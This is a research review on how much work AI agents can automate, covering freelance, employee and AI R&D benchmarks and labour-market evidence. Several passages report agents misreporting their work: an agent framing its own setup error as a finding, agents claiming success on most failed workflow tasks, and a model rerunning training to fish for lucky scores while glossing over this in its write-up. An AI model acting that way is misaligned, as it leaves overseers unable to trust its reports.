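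The AI's success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased, so the Center for AI Safety does not calculate time horizons from these results. Transcribing a piece of music may be quick for a skilled person but beyond current agents, while the same agents can finish in minutes some programming or digital art that would take a person hours.

This result is closer to the flat curve in the MIT study than to METR's steep one, even though RLI projects involve files, software and many connected steps. METR's curve may therefore be a poor guide to long projects outside software development. But no model had more than 38 successes, so the test could miss a moderate decline, and the longer projects may also involve different kinds of work.

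A 16% success rate could still be useful to a client, because checking the work takes much less time than doing it. The judges in the original study took 11 minutes on average, while the median project took a professional over 11 hours. At the average price of $633, a 15.8% chance of acceptable work is worth about $100. Trying AI first would save money if running the agent and checking the result cost less than that. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so it might not have met this condition. Checking would also be harder for a client than for the judges, who could compare the work with a professional's version.

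### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Freelancers can often do a project without knowing much about the client's organization, but employees usually need to know more. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* describes an early test of AI on employees' work. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, chose three tasks that its staff had done, mostly from his own work, to cover the main things that hold AI back. The agents failed all three, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Because he chose the tasks partly for their difficulty, the results are weak evidence of how much of his ordinary week's work AI could have done.

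In October 2026, Epoch AI published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

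Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The criteria came from the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. No model reliably scored 100%. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

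The models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a human designer given the same task made a clean one.

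Newer models have not changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

But AI had already mastered one task, making a basic chart, which Hong and colleagues removed from the October test. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task and earned full marks, the leaders' average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but the number of tasks ready for automation would have risen from zero to one. If researchers keep removing the tasks that AI masters, the score can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

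### What a percentage leaves out

An agent can meet 65% of the criteria without doing 65% of the job. Suppose ten tasks have 20 criteria each. An agent that meets 13 criteria on every task scores 65% without finishing any of them. An agent that meets all 20 criteria on five tasks and six on each of the other five also scores 65%, but it has finished half the tasks.

The percentage is also a poor measure of time saved. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and AI meets only the easier criteria, which account for four of those hours. If the employee then spends an hour finding the AI's mistakes, they still need seven hours for the task, so AI saves 30% of the time. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mostly easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

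Work that earns a full score may still be inadequate if the criteria are incomplete. When Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for RLI, they found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked the judges for an overall verdict instead.

The table shows how much the score depends on what researchers count. In the first three pairs of rows, the AI's work is the same and only the scoring changes.

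| Test and AI | Unit | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports, leaders | One criterion | The work meets it | 65% |
| Epoch Automation Reports, leaders | One staff task | Good enough from an employee, without revision | 0% |
| RLI, GPT-5.5 | One freelance project | An AI judge would accept it | 17.9% |
| RLI, GPT-5.5 | One freelance project | Human judges would accept it | 6.3% |
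| RLI, Manus | One freelance project | Human judges would accept it | 2.5% |
| RLI, Manus | One dollar of project value | Human judges would accept the project | 1.2% |
| GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 | One professional task | Experts rate it at least as good as a professional's work | Just under 50% |

The type of work affects results as much as the scoring does. OpenAI's GDPval has a similar pass rule to RLI, in which experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional on almost half of GDPval's tasks. When RLI appeared a month later, its best score was 2.5%. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GDPval covers activities that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. RLI has much more design, video and 3D work. Success on RLI did not fall with project length, so the kind of work is a more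 likely explanation for the gap than the size of the projects.

Other tests simulate more of an office. APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, gives agents tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, along with files and software. When it came out in January 2026, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks on its first try. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.6% on it.

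Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers workflows across several business applications, and counts a task as complete only if it passes every check. In one analysis of failed tasks, Claude Opus had reported success on 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 on 84% and Gemini on 91%. An employer who checked only the tasks these agents reported as failed would miss most of the failures.

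### Why the scores may be too high

RLI's briefs are unusually complete. The professional who did each project also supplied its brief and files, and the researchers made sure these contained enough information to finish the work. An agent therefore does not have to find out what the client forgot to mention.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells AI training data, includes an example of a correct answer that left out important information. A homeowner who had moved out of a condo in August 2024 asked whether it would be better for taxes to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it did not mention that the homeowner would stop qualifying for the tax break around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. An evaluation that checked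 only whether the answer was correct would have missed this omission.

RLI also excludes projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or using the client's live systems. It leaves out open-ended roles and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. RLI would have excluded the refund project at the payment company for several of these reasons. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could complete every project in RLI and still do worse than people at the kinds of work RLI excludes.

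### Why the scores may be too low

Other exclusions make AI look less capable. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have been uninformative. This makes sense for a benchmark that tracks progress, but it means 15.8% is not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

As in METR's study with maintainers, the agents worked without feedback from people. The instructions in the 2025 tests prohibited them from asking questions. A new employee at Epoch AI might need to revise a first draft too, and that wouldn't mean the employee was unable to do the job.

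Budgets and tools may also hold the scores down. In 2025, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, less than half a percent of the average price of the work. Even Fable 5's limit of $150 was below the median price, although the Center for AI Safety set its limits so that agents would seldom reach them. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through text commands and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop. The difference was only two projects, but NVIDIA's much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 with an unchanged model shows that the system around a model can greatly affect its results.

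These biases do not cancel out to give an estimate for the whole economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks in the O*NET database and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. Coverage was best in computer and mathematical work (29 of 36 occupations) and much worse among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). The map includes only benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered, so AI may already be able to do some of the missing tasks.

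## What has happened to jobs whose main tasks AI or machines can do?

Benchmarks measure what AI can do in a test. Occupations whose main task machines have been able to do for years can help show what employers do with that ability.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines hand out money and take deposits, which used to be most of a bank teller's work. Yet the number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Much of that growth probably came early, since Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, describes the number as steady or slightly rising while the machines spread.

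The usual explanation, from the economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In a passage quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen says the average urban branch went from about 21 tellers to about 13. The number of urban branches grew by 43%, according to Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*. Tellers also spent more of their time selling services and getting to know customers.

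But these figures don't quite explain the steady employment. If each branch needs 13 tellers instead of 21, banks need 62% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. With 43% more branches, they would employ about 11% fewer tellers. Cheaper branches therefore made up for most of the loss, and something else, such as a growing population, must have made up for the rest. Bessen also gives deregulation as one reason banks wanted more branches, so they might have opened some even if there had been no cash machines.

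The number of tellers fell after 2010, and by 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 400,000. Customers had started paying bills and depositing checks on their phones, which gave them less reason to visit a branch, and banks closed branches. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks but helped protect the job by making branches cheaper to run. Those savings could no longer protect it once customers stopped wanting branches.

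### Radiologists

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Inside Story, he thought it completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction from the advice. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, so the prediction about reading images has held up fairly well, but the advice has held up badly.

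The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The projected growth is modest, but an employer who expected to replace radiologists soon would have little reason to pay that much. Experts who spoke to CNN attribute the demand to doctors ordering more scans and to an aging population.

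AI saves radiologists time. A Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop a tool that saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first estimated the risk of cancer, and most low-risk images then went to only one radiologist. In interim results, this cut the reading workload by 44%. If a person still reads every image once, dropping the second reading can save at most 50%, so the trial was close to the limit.

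Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and false alarms were no more common. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though this may be due to chance.

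Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists in Vancouver for *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (2013) and found that they spent only about 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans, teaching and performing procedures. If AI cut the reading time by 44%, it would save 16% of the working day, and each radiologist could handle about 19% more patients. Hospitals would still need just as many radiologists if the number of patients also grew by 19%. If AI did all the reading, each radiologist could handle 56% more. The Vancouver figure is old, and radiologists who mainly screen mammograms probably spend much more of their time reading.

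Customers may also want to deal with a person, as OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out. That applies to a radiologist who tells a patient about a tumor, but much less to one who reads images for a distant hospital.

### Jobs that did shrink

Few occupations have disappeared because of machines. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen examined the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

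Operating the elevator was nearly the whole job, so little was left for operators to do once passengers could press the button themselves. Automation also couldn't increase demand by lowering the price, because passengers had always ridden for free. Yet automatic elevators existed for decades before operators disappeared, so employment figures from that period could have given the false impression that the machines didn't work.

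Freelance writers and translators are a more recent example. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, demand for work that is easy to automate fell by 21% compared with work that depends more on manual skills. Demand for copywriting fell by more than 30%.

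Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an outside count of more than 2.2 million projects that clients posted on Upwork in 2025. Writing projects fell by 32% and translation projects by 20%. But IT and networking projects fell by 27%, and 11 of the 12 main categories declined, so some of the drop in writing and translation may reflect a weak market or clients leaving the platform. The earlier study is better evidence that AI was responsible because it compared work exposed to AI with other work over the same period.

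According to Huxiu, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. These are often single tasks, such as translating a document or writing product descriptions. The client already knows what the text is for and can judge a rough version, so they can hand the task to AI with little more than a prompt. In Garicano's terms, the client has already unbundled the work. A translator who certifies legal documents or manages a company's terminology is harder to replace, and we can infer little about such translators from figures for small contracts.

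The freelancers who remain may also face more competition on price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. In these categories, education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became a better one. The Oxford Internet Institute reports another study in which demand for skills that AI can replace shifted away from experts. Both results fit Autor and Thompson's theory that more people can compete for a job when machines take over its expert tasks.

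### New freelance work

Freelancers have also gained some work from AI. A joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, published on November 10, 2026 and summarized in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of projects and combining tasks in new ways. This resembles the creation of new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework.

Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) uses data up to April 2026. It reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same subcategory and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. These figures come from different sets of contracts, but they suggest that the larger budgets mostly pay for more work and only slightly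 for higher hourly pay.

The study doesn't establish that AI made the projects bigger, since clients who ask for AI may have had more ambitious projects anyway. The comparison also covers only posted projects, so if a client who used to pay $200 for a translation now gets it from ChatGPT, the lost contract doesn't appear in the budget figures. Both companies also benefit when people believe that AI creates freelance work.

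### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence about employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment in November 2022 and June 2026.

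Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

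The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely than those in other occupations to leave or lose their jobs. Their employment fell mainly where people delegated tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where people used it more to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace book knowledge more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience.

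Critics have proposed several other causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet pointed to the rise in interest rates, Lambert and Schindler to remote work, and Frank and colleagues to a decline in exposed occupations that began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. For this they used firms with records going back to 2018:

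| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment of workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Adjusting for interest rates or remote work changes the estimate little, but adjusting for education halves it. The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is hard to say which row is best. Adjusting for education removes an error if the pandemic damaged students' education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at college-level work because so much of that work is in books.

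Another problem is that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground, so some decline was to be expected. But by November 2022 they were back to about their 2018–2019 position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years afterward.

The gap may also be smaller nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree most on education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their results as early warning signs rather than a measurement of AI's effect.

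*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) detected no effect on employment across 321 occupations, but found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most. The employment result is compatible with the payroll study, because a fall limited to the youngest workers can be too small to detect in an average over all ages. The pay results do conflict, since the payroll study found little difference in base salaries. The slowdown in wage growth was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid, who seem unlikely to be the main users of AI, so something else may have slowed their wage growth.

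### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, also points to weak hiring. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

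According to the report, employers never hired the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% smaller than usual in the year to June 2026, while the share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

AI is only a possible cause. The estimate measures how far employment is from an old trend, so it includes the effect of anything that has slowed white-collar hiring since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Even without those events, white-collar employment might not have kept growing at the same rate. The decline of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a trend, but it is measured from April 2023, soon after the boom, which makes the fall look worse than a more typical starting point would.

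### How many people use AI at work

If AI caused much of the shortfall, employers should be using it heavily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

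The Census figure is lower partly because it counts businesses, so a small shop counts as much as a large bank. Neither survey measures how much of the work AI does. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email each morning counts as a daily user, and so does a programmer who runs four agents all day. Firms may also hire fewer people because they expect AI to do more later, so hiring could fall before use rises.

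### Why employment cannot settle the question

Employment depends on how much customers buy and how much labor each unit takes. Suppose a firm uses AI for a share a of its work, and AI saves a share g of the labor on that part. If Q is output and L is employment, with Q₀ and L₀ as their starting values, then

L/L₀ = (Q/Q₀) × (1 − a × g)

Weak AI means that g is small, slow adoption means that a is small, and rising demand means that Q grows. Very different combinations can produce the same employment:

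| Situation | Q/Q₀ | a | g | L/L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms use AI widely, but it saves no labor | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| AI could save half the labor, but nobody uses it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AI saves half the labor where firms use it, and sales grow | 1.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AI saves half the labor on a fifth of the work | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sales fall, and nobody uses AI | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

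The first three firms keep all their staff, but they would react very differently to a better model or a drop in sales. The last two each lose a tenth of their staff, but AI caused the cuts at only one. Savings can also be misleading early on, because a firm reorganizing around AI may need extra staff for a while, as in the productivity J-curve.

The teller case is easier to interpret than the payroll data because Bessen had both the number of tellers per branch and the number of branches, so he could measure the labor savings and the growth in demand separately. ADP's payroll records do not include firms' output, so they cannot be used this way. The firms are also anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check which ones used AI. They compared states instead, and found that employment of the most exposed young workers fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that used Claude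 most for their size. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

Hospitals could provide better evidence about radiologists. They record how many scans they take, and their software usually logs when a radiologist opens an image and signs the report. If hospitals introduced the same AI tool at different times, researchers could compare reading time, the number of scans and radiologists' hours before and after each hospital started using it.

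## Which parts of a research program has AI taken over?

AI research has no unit of output as obvious as a hospital's scans, and until recently nobody had listed its tasks in much detail. The US government's list for computer and information research scientists has 15 entries, some as broad as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks in six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, includes watching training runs, looking after the computers and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task when AI seemed likely to take over one part long before another.

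Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Do everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, such as by looking things up | Work much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
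| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Does the whole task | Do little or nothing |

The ratings are subjective. Averaging them would repeat the main weakness of exposure scores, because people stop being involved in a task only when its rating reaches 5.

Epoch AI also warns that AI may make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research. Human researchers write memos to summarize what they have learned, but AI researchers might pass each other their complete records instead. AI could then fully automate research despite a low rating for writing memos.

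### One project from question to scale-up

Suppose the team that wants to train language models with less computing power suspects that much of its training text is repetitive. Filtering out the repetition might save computing power without making the models worse.

Before a research project starts, somebody has to choose its idea over the alternatives. This takes relatively little of a researcher's time, but the whole project depends on it. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers which parts of their work AI could take over. They all expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. They thought choosing a direction would be much harder to automate, because it takes deep reasoning and new ideas.

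Next, the team has to design a test, deciding how many small models to train and what to keep the same between them. The interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this planning is. Hong and colleagues found in their tests at Epoch AI that AI still has trouble with it.

Then someone writes the filter and the training code. Two of Owen's interviewees predicted that AI agents would build experiments from plain descriptions within five years. For small experiments, this came true in about two years. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had an AI agent write and run every experiment from a researcher's description. AI does worse on code for large systems. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI figures that show agents failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model).

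Once training starts, someone has to watch for runs that stall or crash. The 2024 interviewees thought this would be fairly easy to automate because it is often repetitive, and OpenAI's agents now complete 79% of training-run checks. That seems closer to a 4 than a 5 by Epoch AI's definitions, since a person still has to handle the rest. The agents also complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but a project like this one would take people weeks.

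The model trained on the filtered data may look 1% better, and the team has to work out whether the filter helped or the difference is due to chance. Somebody then has to decide whether to use the filter in the company's next large training run. A mistake could waste far more computing power than all the small experiments together, and a company trains too few large models to learn much by trial and error. Epoch AI divided such tasks more finely because people disagree about how much taste they require.

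### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

People who expect AI to take over coding first often name research taste as the last bottleneck. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes strategic taste, "picking what mountain to climb on", from tactical taste, which is choosing how to climb it. The team needs strategic taste to decide to work on training data rather than the model's design, and tactical taste to choose the next experiment.

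Strategic taste is hard to test because a choice of direction can take years to prove right or wrong. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark therefore tests whether models agree with experts. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with 77% of these preferences, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

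But the experts agreed with each other barely more often than chance before they discussed the proposals and revised their scores. A reader of *TASTE*, a LessWrong post about the results, objected that the models had no such discussion. Nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn used TasteVal to measure tactical taste by results instead of opinions. It has eight open-ended AI R&D tasks, such as choosing training data, training language models from scratch and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, proposes an experiment in words. A second AI, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then proposes the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the Researcher's coding skill hardly matters. Each attempt can use one H100, an AI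 chip, for up to 40 hours.

Twenty-four human experts played the same role, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read up on the subject first, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

The main score is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs C_expert hours of computing to reach a certain result, and the model needs C_model hours, then

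multiplier = C_expert / C_model

Suppose an expert scores 0.90 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, while a model scores 1.00 after 20 hours and 1.10 after 40. The model matched the expert's final score in half the time, so its multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on seven of the tasks, having refused to do one, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 because results varied greatly between tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 0.03. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every 3 months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

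Final results have improved much more slowly. In the invented example, the model was twice as fast but finished only 10% ahead. When extra hours bring small gains, a slightly better result can take many more hours of computing. TasteVal's measure of final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. Opus 5.5 therefore saves a lot of experiment compute, but its research is not 2.3 times as good.

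The comparison disadvantages the models by setting their average attempt against the best of two or more experts. But every task comes with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had not worked under these harder conditions, so their results might have fallen too.

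The models were also worse at judging whether a result was due to chance. The strongest experts started by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. In the project on repetitive text, that mistake could lead to scaling up a filter that has no effect.

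A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment does not need to run it. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current pace, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This is much slower progress than one would expect from the compute multiplier.

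An AI sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may have been too little for anyone to invent one.

TasteVal does not test strategic taste, since the Researcher is given the problem. It also allows only one experiment at a time, while AI companies run many at once and at a much larger scale. The results are good evidence that AI can choose and interpret small experiments once a person has settled on a question and a way to score the answer.

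### A research project from start to finish

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that leaves more to the AI. In InnovationEval, a model must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the model has never seen. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI had to come up with ideas, build them, analyze the results and decide when to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times TasteVal's limit.

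GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. While working, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up. A manager who relied on the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded.

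Newer models still failed to match the SDPO paper, even though their training data probably included it, so they had trouble carrying out the idea, not just coming up with it.

A single project is weak evidence of how often AI would succeed at others, and the standard was high because SDPO is a published success. Many human teams with the same budget would have found nothing as good, and most such failures go unreported. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their result is also compatible with TasteVal's, because a Researcher can do well in TasteVal by combining known methods, while InnovationEval required something new.

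### Who chose the problems in mathematics and physics?

Mathematics and theoretical physics need no laboratory, so AI should face fewer practical obstacles in these fields. AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI's proof, released in September 2026, shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. AI also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns when random connections on a grid form an infinite cluster.

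People chose these problems. In some other cases, the person who prompted the agent had no formal mathematical expertise and probably added little to the proof. But a mathematician had already stated the question precisely, and stating questions precisely is a large part of the work in a new area.

Even so, proving a famous conjecture is much more than a task. An agent has to set intermediate goals, judge whether an approach is working and drop it if it isn't. A research program involves all of this, but it also involves deciding whether some other question would be more worthwhile, which the agent never has to do.

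In theoretical physics, AI agents working alone have not made a notable breakthrough, though they are extremely good at calculations. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search, it still solved 46, probably because it had memorized much of the literature. In several cases, Chandra and colleagues first marked its answer wrong, then found a mistake in the expert's solution.

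The experts who supplied the problems had to make sure that each one had a known answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. Many took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions. In one example, the original paper dealt with a five-dimensional spacetime, and the agent had to adapt the paper's equations to four dimensions, which was about a day's work for one of its authors. Chandra and colleagues compare such problems to the exercises that a new graduate student might get. They also advised contributors to publish any important open problems themselves instead of submitting them.

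Physicists normally reach a calculation like this only after they have constructed a theory, asked the right questions about it and turned a question into something they can calculate. If the calculation is too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are bad at changing direction in this way, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. They couldn't quantify this impression, but another benchmark gives it some support. *PHYRD* (2026) includes tasks in which a model has to work out what follows from a theory under changed conditions. Models made far fewer calculation errors with tools than without, but about as many conceptual errors.

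If choosing questions is the main thing left to people, it may not keep many of them busy, since one mathematician could supply conjectures to a great many agents. AI could therefore do most of the work in a field with a long list of well-posed problems while people still chose every question, at least until the list ran short. Some problems in AI research are well-posed, such as reaching the same test score with less computing power, but others are not, such as deciding what a new model ought to be good at.

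### Measuring automation inside AI companies

Benchmarks can't show how much of their research AI companies have actually handed over. They may also lag behind, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, points out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that companies could collect, including these:

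| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks have gone to AI, and whether people now mostly check its work | People may spend longer on a task because it has become more valuable |
| Capital's share of R&D spending | Whether computing is replacing paid human work | It also rises when a company buys more computing for experiments |
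| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | A growing company may keep hiring even if each project needs fewer |
| How the company divides its computing power | How much goes to AI agents that do research | Agents may use more computing without achieving more |
| Staff surveys | Which teams think AI speeds them up | Developers in METR's first trial felt faster when they were slower |
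| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has a say in choices such as what to scale up | A person may approve AI's choice without much thought |

Suppose a team spends $10 million a year on salaries and $30 million on computing, so capital's share of spending is 75%. If the team replaces half its staff with AI agents that cost $3 million to run, the share rises to 87%. But the share would also rise to 87% if the team kept everyone and increased its computing budget to $66 million to run bigger experiments. Either the number of researchers or a breakdown of what the computing was used for would distinguish the two cases.

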